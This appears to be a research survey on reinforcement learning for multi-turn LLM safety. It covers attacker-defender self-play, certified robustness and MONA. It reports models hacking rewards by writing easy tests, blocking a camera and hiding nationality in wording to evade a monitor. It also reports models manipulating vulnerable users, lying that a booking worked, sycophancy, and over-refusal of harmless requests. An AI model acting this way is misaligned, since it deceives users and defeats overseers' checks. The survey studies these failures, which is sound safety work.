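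Counting tokens is a crude measure, though, because training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating one. By that estimate, *MTSA* needs about 16% *less* arithmetic than last-turn training. It may still take longer, because a model must generate text one token at a time but can process all the tokens of a training example together. *MTSA* reports that sampling and resampling conversations took a long time. The count also seems to leave out running the reward model and training the attacker.

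#### Rare failures again

Paired rollouts also have difficulty with rare failures. Suppose one reply leads to harm 1% of the time and another leads to harm 10% of the time. A single pair of rollouts ends the same way 89% of the time, which gives the two replies equal rewards. The developer needs about 50 pairs to distinguish them with reasonable confidence (two standard errors).

A GRPO group with equal scores has no effect, but REFUEL's loss counts a tie as evidence that the two replies are equally good and keeps their relative probability where it was. The model mostly learns to stay as it is unless there are enough pairs for the occasional large difference in reward to correct this.

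*MTSA* reduces the problem by branching from turns where the model has already given a harmful reply, so failures are common among the rollouts even if they are rare in ordinary conversations. GRPO normally starts every conversation from the opening message, so its rollouts include a failure only when one happens to arise. Being able to return to a dangerous history is arguably more valuable for safety than being able to do without a critic. But a model that trains only on dangerous histories learns little about harmless ones, which is partly why each round includes 1,000 harmless prompts.

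### Iterative Policy Optimization: a critic that holds still

Paired rollouts need a user to finish every conversation. Iterative Policy Optimization, which Jiang and colleagues developed at Meta, avoids this by learning from logged conversations to predict how new ones would end.

A learned Q-function is a critic in the broad sense, so this method keeps the critic but trains it differently. PPO updates the critic and the policy together, and errors in each can make the other worse. Here the Q-function stays fixed while the policy learns. The Q-function is also trained on observed returns, not on its own predictions for later turns, so there is no temporal-difference error to pass backwards.

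#### Why single-turn training can improve a whole conversation

Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one. Jiang and colleagues prove that if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,y)\big]$$

at every history $s$, then the new policy's expected return over the whole conversation is at least as high as the old policy's. In other words, it is enough to improve one reply at a time, provided that the reward for each reply is its Q-value.

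We can see why by changing policies one reply at a time. Suppose the new policy writes the first reply and the old policy writes the rest. $Q^{\pi}$ is the expected return in exactly this case, so by assumption the expected return is at least as high as before. If the new policy also writes the second reply, the expected return still can't fall, because the same assumption applies at whatever history the conversation has reached. Repeating this for each later turn replaces the old policy completely without lowering the expected return.

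The Q-function gives the value of a reply when the old policy writes all later replies, which limits what the model can learn in a single round. In the earlier example of a risky request, the model could learn in one round to act on what the user says about their purpose, and in the next to ask about it. This works only if the first batch already contains some questions from the model and some revealing answers from users.

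#### Error terms

In practice, the Q-function is inaccurate and GRPO doesn't find the best policy. Let $\epsilon_Q$ be the largest error of the Q-function for any history and reply, and let $\delta_s$ be how far the optimiser falls short at history $s$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the old policy, Jiang and colleagues show that the new policy's expected return can fall below the old one's by at most

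$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[2\epsilon_Q+\delta_s-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\Big].$$

The average is over the histories that the new policy reaches. The Q-function's error counts twice because the Q-function may overrate the new policy's replies and underrate the old policy's.

In the experiments, $\beta$ is zero, which leaves only the two error terms. The expression is then never negative, so it limits how much worse the new policy can be but doesn't guarantee an improvement. The limit is loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, as in the experiments, the factor in front is 10, and an error of 0.05 allows the return to fall by as much as 1.0, which is more than the untrained model's returns of between 0.25 and 0.80.

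The definition of $\epsilon_Q$ requires the Q-function to be accurate for every reply, including replies that the old policy never gave. This is the main danger, because GRPO trains the model towards replies with high scores, and some of those will be replies that the Q-function overrates. Jiang and colleagues recognise this coverage problem and suggest collecting conversations with a more varied policy, for example by prompting the model to change its tone or length. But those conversations would no longer reflect the policy under training, and correcting for this would complicate the method.

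#### Why no live user simulator is needed

During training, the model writes eight alternative replies to a logged history, and the Q-function scores each one without waiting for a user to answer, because it has already learned from the logs how users tend to respond. Users take part only between training runs, when they talk to the released model. In principle, these users can be real people, which would remove the errors of a simulated user.

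The experiments used a language model in place of real users and ran four rounds of 400 conversations each. The method needed little compute. The four rounds took 3 to 27 hours on two A100 processors, depending on the task.

#### Results on negotiation

A comparison with *ArCHer* on the six negotiation tasks helps show whether how the Q-function is trained matters. Iterative Policy Optimization averaged 0.62, while *ArCHer* averaged 0.55 with its original critic. *ArCHer* averaged only 0.49 with a critic of the same design as the Q-function in Iterative Policy Optimization, so the network's design doesn't explain Iterative Policy Optimization's advantage.

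The comparison favors Iterative Policy Optimization in one respect. Every method had to learn from fixed batches, while PPO normally collects fresh conversations throughout training. The comparison also used a variant of *ArCHer* adapted to logged data. The results show that Iterative Policy Optimization is suited to learning from fixed batches, but not that it would beat a well-tuned critic with unlimited access to users.

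It also didn't score highest on every task. On dividing camping supplies, it scored 0.45, behind *ArCHer* at 0.53 and a simpler method, multi-turn KTO, at 0.54. Multi-turn KTO labels every reply in a conversation as good or bad according to whether the negotiators reached an agreement.

Not every round of training helped. The averages above come from each method's best round, which Jiang and colleagues chose by performance on the training scenarios. On the joint-project task, the return on new scenarios was 0.65 after the chosen round but only 0.51 after the fourth, barely above the untrained model's 0.48. Keeping the best version so far is a sensible precaution, but a developer needs reliable measurements to identify it.

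Iterative Policy Optimization helped a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, very little on a task where the model rarely reached agreement before training. On this camping task, it raised the model's return only from 0.02 to 0.06. On the joint-project task, the return rose from 0.27 to 0.83. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the starting model has to reach enough agreements to provide a useful signal.

#### Using the method for safety

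Nobody has tested this method on safety. It would avoid tied GRPO groups, because the Q-function gives each reply a graded score even if the judge only passes or fails finished conversations. But the Q-function would still have to learn from the failures, and if 1% of conversations fail, a batch of 400 contains only about four. GRPO would then divide small differences in predicted risk by their standard deviation, enlarging prediction errors along with real differences.

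In negotiation, a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ encourages the model to reach a deal quickly. If harm earns −1, the same discount reduces the penalty for harm at the tenth turn to −0.39, so a model could raise its return by delaying the harm. Since conversations end, a developer could set $\gamma$ to 1 to remove this incentive and replace the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the bound with the maximum number of turns.

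Learning from real users also exposes them to the failures recorded in the logs. This may be acceptable when a sales assistant loses a deal, but less so when a model gives someone dangerous advice. Developers could use simulated attackers to collect the risky conversations, but this would bring back the simulator that the method was meant to avoid.

### A bandit that chooses once per conversation

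*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* avoids assigning credit to individual replies by making only one long-term decision per conversation. A *micro* policy writes the replies and learns from plentiful short-term feedback. A *macro* policy chooses how the micro policy should behave and learns from the outcome of the whole conversation.

Both policies are contextual bandits. This is reasonable for the macro policy because its choice for one user doesn't affect which user arrives next. The choice does affect the whole conversation, but the final score already includes those effects.

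In the conversation test, the micro policy is a version of Llama-2-7B trained to follow a weighting of harmlessness and helpfulness given in its prompt. The macro policy chooses either a weight of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, or the reverse. Its context is a short description of the user, either a child who wants to avoid harmful content or an expert who wants accurate and relevant answers.

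Each conversation begins with a question from Anthropic's data and lasts five turns, with another copy of Llama-2 simulating the user. The simulated user rates individual turns, and the comparison uses these ratings as the short-term reward. At the end, Llama-3-70B reads the whole conversation and scores the user's satisfaction as 0 or 1.

The macro policy learns from logged conversations in which the weighting was chosen at random. For a user description $x_i$, a weighting $a_i$ and a final score $r_i$, it maximises

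$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability with which the logging system chose that weighting. Since each weighting had a probability of one half, a policy that always picks the cautious weighting for children counts the children's conversations with that weighting twice and ignores the others. This gives an unbiased estimate of how well the policy would do without running any new conversations.

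The policy that adapted the weighting to the user achieved the highest satisfaction over whole conversations across five random seeds. Each fixed weighting worked well for only one kind of user. Training only for single-turn ratings did worse because some replies that were acceptable on their own contributed to harm over the five turns.

The test shows that feedback on whole conversations can correct a short-sighted choice, but the choice was very simple. With two kinds of user and two weightings, the macro policy only had to compare four averages, and the user descriptions made the right answer nearly obvious. None of the simulated users was malicious or misrepresented who they were. The final score also measured user satisfaction, which for a malicious user is highest when the model complies.

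The method is efficient because it has so few options to choose from. In a separate toy recommendation problem, it needed between 10 and 62 times fewer long-term examples than Q-learning, a standard method for MDPs. The macro policy there chose among eight settings, while Q-learning had to learn a value for every combination of items. The comparison also leaves out the short-term data and uses a basic form of Q-learning that can't generalise across situations.

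Estimating even four averages takes a lot of data when failures are rare. A developer needs about 1,200 conversations with each setting to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% failure rate by two standard errors. The macro policy also chooses the weighting before the conversation begins. If a user who looks like a harmless expert starts to escalate at turn three, the weighting that favours helpfulness stays in place until the end. The micro policy can still refuse, but only if its short-term training included learning to recognise the danger.

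## What changes when the user is an adversary who adapts?

An MDP assumes that users follow fixed rules. Users can react to what the model writes, but the probability of each reaction to the same reply and history stays the same throughout training. A simulated attacker can therefore tailor every message to the model's last reply, as SaFeR-Steer's tutor does, and the model still faces an MDP. If the attacker learns from one conversation to the next, however, these probabilities change and the problem becomes a two-player Markov game.

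When the attacker adapts, value estimates based on its earlier behavior go out of date, including those of a critic trained on old conversations. In the earlier example of a risky request, the value of asking about the user's purpose drops from 0.6 to −1.2 if the attacker learns to lie convincingly every time. *MTSA* alternates between training the attacker and training the model, so the model faces a fixed opponent within each round, but the values from one round may be wrong in the next.

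### The average user and the worst user

Let $\nu$ be the rule by which a user writes messages, and $J(\pi,\nu)$ the expected return when policy $\pi$ talks to that user. A developer can aim for either of two objectives:

$$\text{average case:}\;\; \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\nu\sim\mathcal{U}}\big[J(\pi,\nu)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case:}\;\; \max_\pi\, \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}} J(\pi,\nu)$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the mix of users the developer expects, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of attackers the model should withstand. In the worst case, the attacker chooses second because it can study a released model before deciding how to attack it.

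The two objectives can favour different replies. Suppose that malicious users in the example lie 20% of the time on average. Asking is then worth 0.24 and refusing is worth 0, so the average-case model asks. The worst attacker always lies, so the worst-case model refuses everyone, including the 80% of users who mean no harm, even though their behaviour is the same in both cases.

Safety researchers usually define the worst case over the whole conversation. Yan and colleagues define the attacker's goal as maximising the probability of unsafe content at any turn, and the defender's goal as minimising it, so the defender fails if even one turn is unsafe.

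### How per-turn safety compounds

If each reply is safe with probability at least $p$, whatever the attacker writes and whatever safe exchanges came before, then all $k$ replies are safe with probability at least $p^k$. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of $p = 0.95$, for which the guaranteed probability is 0.60 over 10 turns, 0.36 over 20 and 0.08 over 50. It stays above 0.9 for only two turns. To keep it above 0.9 for 20 turns, a developer would have to raise $p$ to about 0.995.

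These figures are lower bounds, and a real conversation may be much safer. They hold even if turns are dependent, since $p$ already covers the worst safe history. But Liu, Chong and colleagues construct a system with independent turns whose safety is exactly $p^k$, so proving a better bound requires further assumptions about the conversation.

### Safety persistence

Liu, Chong and colleagues look for such an assumption using a *state-adversarial MDP*. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines this as an MDP in which an adversary alters what the learner observes but not the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) explains that in a robust MDP, the learner instead prepares for the worst transition probabilities. A state-adversarial MDP also differs from a Markov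 game, in which both players see the true state.

The name does not quite fit dialogue. In the certification paper, the state is a list of numbers that represents the history, and the attacker may edit each user message slightly. The edited message becomes part of the history, so the attacker changes the true state as well. This makes the problem closer to a Markov game in which the attacker has very few moves.

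The added assumption is *safety persistence*. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the safety margin, meaning the distance from state $s$ to the nearest unsafe state. A system has $(\alpha,\beta)$-safety persistence if, from any safe state and against any permitted attacker,

$$\Pr\big[\,s' \text{ is safe and } \Delta(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,\Delta(s)\,\big] \ge \beta .$$

In words, the next state $s'$ is safe and keeps at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the margin, with probability at least $\beta$. All $k$ turns are then safe with probability at least $\beta^k$, which is at least $1 - k(1-\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.98$, the second bound gives at least a 90% chance that five turns are all safe. A developer could use this bound to limit the length of a conversation.

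Liu, Chong and colleagues present $\beta^k$ as an improvement on $p^k$ when $\beta$ is larger than $p$. But if both numbers are exact, $\beta$ can't be larger, because its definition requires the next state to keep its margin as well as be safe. Persistence therefore helps only when the estimate of $p$ is too low. For LLaMA-2-7B the two estimates are close, 0.79 for $\beta$ and 0.78 for $p$, giving five-turn bounds of 0.31 and 0.29.

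Grouping similar conversations can help more. Suppose a turn is safe with probability 0.98 when the conversation stays within a group and 0.7 when it moves to another. With three moves in 20 turns, the bound on the probability that every turn is safe is $0.98^{17} \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.24$, whereas assuming 0.7 at every turn gives less than 0.001. However, an attacker who can change the subject at will can force a move at every turn, which lowers the bound to less than 0.001 again.

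### What the certificate covers

The table compares the combined bound with the share of conversations that stayed safe when the user escalated gradually. All the models date from 2023 or 2024.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns (%) | Measured, 5 turns (%) | Bound, 10 turns (%) | Measured, 10 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55 | 78 | 32 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 74 | 28 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 | 65 | 22 | 49 |
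| LLaMA-2-7B | 36 | 55 | 13 | 38 |
| Vicuna-7B | 28 | 46 | 8 | 30 |

Measured safety exceeds the bound in every case. Liu, Chong and colleagues take this as confirmation, but it is weak evidence because the escalating messages came from fixed templates that could not adapt to the model's replies. A stronger attacker might do more damage. The researchers also estimated $\beta$ from 100 sampled pairs of states and messages per group, and their confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for an attacker who searches for the most harmful edit.

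The certificate's most important limit is that it covers only changes of up to five characters per message, roughly a few typing errors. Allowing seven characters lowers LLaMA-2's five-turn bound from 0.36 to 0.24. A user who rewords a request or divides it across turns changes far more than that, so the guarantee no longer applies. Liu, Chong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring changes in meaning instead, but that requires a reliable single-turn guarantee against such changes, which they do not supply.

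### Training the attacker and the defender together

A developer can also approach the worst case by training an attacker alongside the model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a prompt, the defender answers it, and a classifier scores the answer for harm and refusal.

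The Self-RedTeam paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's expected reward is never negative for any prompt. A plain refusal scores zero, so the defender can always secure at least that much. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would use it, and the game would not be at equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and a model that refuses everything can satisfy its bound. Self-RedTeam discourages blanket refusal by including harmless prompts, which the attacker rewrites to look suspicious, and penalising the defender for refusing them.

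Three later systems, AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO, train the attacker and the defender as separate models. All of their defenders with published results learned from exchanges of one prompt and one reply, so each is a contextual bandit whose contexts come from an opponent. The table shows the percentages before and after training for Qwen2.5-7B. Compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, and the WildJailbreak requests in that column are harmless but worded to resemble attacks.

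| System | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Compliance, WildJailbreak | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100.0 → 94.4 | 82.4 → 81.2 |
| MAGIC | 36.3 → 5.5 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 18.8 → 8.1 | 85.9 → 31.7 | 99.2 → 95.6 | 95.6 → 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 99.2 → 88.8 | 95.6 → 93.6 |

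The rows aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different judges and selections of prompts, so the same untrained model starts from different scores. AdvGame and MAGIC also drew their training prompts from WildJailbreak, while AdvGRPO took only its harmless prompts from there.

#### AdvGame

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that compares two replies to the same rewritten prompt. For a harmless request, the judge prefers the more helpful reply. For a harmful one, it prefers the reply that better steers the user towards safe, related information. The attacker is rewarded when the defender confuses the two kinds of request. The researchers did not simply give the attacker the opposite of the defender's reward, because the attacker could then win by making the defender write gibberish.

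Three automated attacks that adjust to the model under test also succeeded less often against the defender, with success rates falling from 45–62% to 7–25%. The defender's general ability barely changed on most tests.

The learning attacker contributed less than other parts of the training method. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving, the attack success rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, though it rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. Replacing the pairwise judge with one that scores single replies raised the rates to 14.1% and 30.8%. The largest effect came from the model that generates the training replies. The full system uses a moving average of recent versions, and using only the latest version raised the rates to 19.9% and 49.5%.

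The effect on honest users depended on the base model. On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmless requests worded like attacks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, but compliance on XSTest rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have missed the drop.

#### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes its framework as multi-turn, but its formal game has one prompt and one reply. In its algorithm, the defender answers a single attack and learns through GRPO. A classifier rewards the defender for safe replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward, plus a small one for correct formatting.

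Other work requires a stricter equilibrium than Self-RedTeam does, in which the defender gives the best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This strengthens the theorem, which still covers only a single exchange.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system over several turns, after changing the attacker's instructions so it could use earlier replies. They do not make clear whether the defender trained in this setting. The attacker achieved 94.9% of harmful goals in at least one of ten attempts before training and 85.4% after it. The share of individual attack prompts that succeeded fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. On WildGuardTest, a single-turn test, attack success fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. The tests differ in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that most of the protection learned on single prompts did not carry over to conversations.

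#### AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, use GPT-4.1 as the judge. On harmful requests, the defender's reward is one minus the attack score,

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200},$$

where $a$ measures how closely the reply matches the attacker's aim, $c$ its harmful content and $d$ its detail, each from 0 to 10. A relevant and detailed reply with no harmful content still has an attack score of 0.5, so the defender earns more by refusing than by giving such a reply. On harmless requests, the reward is $ad/100$, which favours relevant, detailed answers. Each batch contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

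The attacker starts with some training because, if both models start untrained, the defender blocks nearly everything and has little to learn from. This is the same problem as tied GRPO groups. A stronger attacker produced a safer but more cautious defender, as the two AdvGRPO rows in the table show. Knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use AdvGRPO to train attackers over several turns. Against GPT-4.1, the 14B attacker succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench goals with one message and 91.0% with up to five. But they label all the co-trained defenders in their main results as single-turn. Even their multi-turn mode treats each turn as a separate training example with its own score. Applied to a defender, this mode would train it on conversations generated with its own current policy, but would optimize each reply only for that turn's score.

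### A game that lasts the whole run

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a defender over many turns for tool-using agents, which carry out tasks by calling software. The attacker, which isn't the user, hides instructions in the text that tools return and can try several times during one task. The defender's reward is 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without completing it and −1 if an attack succeeds. The −0.2 penalty discourages an agent from staying safe by doing nothing.

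Both players learn with PPO, each with its own critic over the whole run. They also play against saved earlier versions of each other, so the defender keeps facing attacks it has already learned to resist. The table shows results on attacks that adapt during a run.

| Training | Attack success (%) | Tasks completed safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| PPO against fixed attacks | 31.0 | 46.7 |
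| Both players learn, no saved opponents | 28.1 | 52.9 |
| Both players learn, with saved opponents | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| The same, then imitation of safe runs | 0.2 | 76.2 |

Letting the attacker learn made the defender safer and more useful. But most of the final improvement came from later supervised training on 5,760 runs in which stronger models completed their tasks safely, mostly while under attack. In controlled comparisons, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that the earlier training against the attacker improved the results of this supervised stage. The test attacker could adapt within a run, but its weights were frozen, so the 0.2% is not a worst-case figure.

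*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) also trains an attacker and a defender over multi-turn tool use. It points out that a zero-sum reward favours tasks that lower the defender's average score, whether or not the defender's results vary. A task that the defender always fails would earn the attacker the most reward, but a group-relative method would learn nothing from it.

### Does a trained attacker resemble real users?

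A trained attacker tries only some of the attacks that hostile people might use. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches, because the reward reinforces whatever already works. Adding a bonus for less predictable wording raised a measure of variety only from 0.30 to 0.34 and cut attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%. They suggest the lack of variety may explain why the defender was worse at resisting unfamiliar attacks.

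Human attackers remain harder to stop than automated ones. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a defender to state whether it would comply or refuse before writing its reply. The user's messages were scripted and only the final turn received a reward, so this is a contextual bandit whose context is the conversation. On Llama-3.1-8B, one version stayed safe in 98.8% of conversations built from the automated attacks used in training, but in only 58.5% of those written by human testers. A version trained with an external judge reached 71.1% on the human attacks. Averaged over five safety tests, both versions beat *MTSA* and MUSE-D trained on the same data, so the short horizon did not put them at a disadvantage on these tests.

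These attackers reveal even less about ordinary users, most of whom have no harmful purpose. Training on equal numbers of hostile and harmless conversations can make a model greatly overestimate the chance that a user is malicious. Suppose a request is four times as common in hostile conversations as in harmless ones. If half the training conversations are hostile, someone who sends that request has an 80% chance of being malicious. If only 1% of real conversations are hostile, the chance is about 4%. In the earlier example, the model should answer when the chance is below 10%, so it should answer this request after release, but it would have learned to refuse it in training.

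The developer can keep the equal mix, which supplies enough attacks to learn from, and give each hostile example less weight in the loss. Choosing the weight is hard because one attacker can start hundreds of conversations and the share of hostile traffic can change after release.

Adding harmless conversations to the training data may not be enough to prevent over-refusal. Ma and colleagues found that a larger share of hostile dialogues improved resistance to human attackers but greatly increased over-refusal. Raising the share of harmless dialogues reduced over-refusal only slightly. Even with an equal mix, refusals on XSB, a test of harmless requests that look risky, rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B. The harmless dialogues matched the attacks in length and form, but they came from a general chat collection and probably included few requests that sounded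 dangerous.

MAGIC's attacker rewrites harmless prompts to look suspicious, and the defender trains on them. When Wen and colleagues trained the defender on plain prompts without the attacker, it answered only 49.6% of harmless requests worded like attacks, compared with 96.8% for the full system. Harmful requests also succeeded less often against this defender, at 12.7% compared with 19.8% for the full system. On this test, the main benefit of training with the attacker was fewer refusals of harmless requests.

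## Can rewarding long-run outcomes make a model less safe?

Training can produce a model that manipulates its users. If the reward depends on how a conversation ends, training reinforces any reply that raises that reward, including one that makes the user or the judge easier to please. Researchers have produced such behaviour in small tasks built to allow it. But the best-known case of learned manipulation in dialogue took only a single reply, so a short horizon would not have prevented it.

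Suppose a user wants help with a job application letter, and the model starts by proposing a checklist for judging it. A demanding checklist earns 0.6 and an easy one earns 0.5. The model then writes the letter, and the user scores it against the checklist, giving 0.5 with the demanding checklist and 0.9 with the easy one. The easy checklist has the higher return, 1.4 against 1.1, although the letter is no better. The allergy question in the cake conversation had the higher return by the same arithmetic. The MDP objective does not distinguish a reply that improves the rest of the conversation from one that makes the scoring more lenient.

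A model rewarded only for its current reply has no training incentive to propose the easy checklist. It also has no incentive to ask about allergies, unless the judge gives credit for the question.

### MONA: short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the useful kind of foresight and drop the other. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, an overseer estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This approval, $r^A$, is added to the immediate reward, $r^I$, and training maximises only the total for the current step:

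$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,y) = r^I(s,y) + r^A(s,y).$$

The overseer must judge whether the action looks useful before seeing what it leads to. Most overseers would see why asking about allergies is useful, but would not see a use for an easy checklist. If the overseer's approval perfectly predicted the measured reward, training would produce the same policy as the MDP, including the easy checklist. MONA therefore protects users only where the overseer's approval differs from the flawed reward that the action would eventually lead to.

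MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high return through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the immediate result and its scores. An agent trained with MONA can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action. It may also stumble on a long-term hack whose first step happens to look good, so the theorem does not rule out multi-step reward hacking.

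### Three tests of the short horizon

The researchers built three tasks in which an early step can corrupt a later score.

| Task | Early step | How it can pay off later | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write tests for a program | Easy tests let a poor program pass | High measured score, poor programs | Lower measured score, better programs |
| Loan application | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality | The summary hints at nationality | Decisions depend on nationality | Decisions do not |
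| Camera Dropbox | Move boxes on a grid | Blocking a camera lets the agent score twice | Blocks the camera | Scores once |

Both methods received the same reward at each step, and only the horizon differed, which is rare in the dialogue experiments.

The loan task shows how hard such a strategy can be to detect. The task is designed so that an applicant's cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A language model first rewrites the application, with a monitor penalising any mention of nationality, and then decides from the rewritten text alone. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. When only the nationality on an application was changed, the rewritten text described the same finances in a more doubtful tone. With MONA, the model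 reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in its wording. The researchers suggest that it was already reluctant to mention nationality and that this reluctance shaped the strategies it tried.

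These results show that the mechanism exists, but they don't measure how common it is. The two language tasks have just two steps and no user, and the researchers chose rewards that the hack could exploit. They also told the coding model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement during training.

### Where the foresight comes from

Instead of relying on an overseer's guess, a developer could let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and score the result. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, the hacking returned. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed decision-maker responded to the tone. Training on one step at a time did not prevent the hacking once the reward depended on an outcome.

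CollabLLM and Iterative Policy Optimization train on one reply at a time, but they reward each reply based on later outcomes. They will therefore reward a reply that raises later scores by making the user less critical, so a one-turn horizon doesn't make them safe in MONA's sense.

One reason to still use outcomes is to reduce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy can succeed in one reply, so MONA cannot fix it. Farquhar and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues, who try to reduce it by showing raters the simulated results of a reply. But this may also make multi-step hacking possible again.

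### What MONA costs

The programs in the coding task were better despite their lower measured score. MONA's real drawback is that a model cannot learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a mistake. They considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

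A developer can also choose an intermediate horizon, counting the measured reward for a few steps and the overseer's approval after that. In Camera Dropbox, lengthening the horizon made hacking more likely, but an agent with an unreliable overseer needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a very noisy overseer, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. A slightly longer horizon can also do worse. In a small problem constructed to show this, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

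*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined replacing the ideal overseer with a learned model. In the data released with the original work, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained using MONA with an ideal overseer never hacked the reward and did the task as intended in 99.9%. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

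That result is weak evidence about learned overseers in general, because the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that mostly fails at its task also has few chances to cheat. And Heath's overseer learned partly from examples of the hack, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone to be able to recognise a hack.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

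*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chat models on ratings from simulated users. The main experiments covered four kinds of conversation and used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training.

| Conversation | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit |
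| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | 2 | To lie that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with the user, however extreme the view |

In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made most users reward good advice and only a few reward encouragement of their harmful habits. When just 2% of users were open to this manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from their profiles and encouraged those habits, but behaved well with everyone else. A developer who reads 50 random conversations from this population has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

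The profiles described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model learned to target the vulnerable group even faster when the two groups differed only in their favourite colour. In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user and identical opening messages, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Clarifying questions were valuable for safety because they let a model learn about a user before answering, but here the model used what it learned to exploit users.

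#### Per reply or per conversation?

The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10, and Williams and colleagues averaged the ratings over each conversation. They treated every reply in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a good example and every reply in the worst-rated sixteenth as a bad one. In the two-turn conversations, the first reply could therefore get credit for the second reply's rating. The therapy conversations had only one turn, so the 2% result comes from a contextual bandit.

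The lie about a booking is also rewarded immediately, because the user cannot see that the tool failed. Only the advice conversations have a clearly delayed reward. If the user takes the risk, the simulation makes the experience pleasant, and later ratings rise. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic. They also did not train a version that credited each reply only with its own rating, so the second turn's contribution is unknown.

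#### Remedies that failed

Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In the therapy conversations, it improved the model's scores on public safety tests without making the model much safer. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests often did not change even for the most harmful models, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they were no different from the original model's.

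The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, which the filter often missed. A per-turn safety judge could fail in the same way, by penalising the manipulation it detects and missing the subtler kind.

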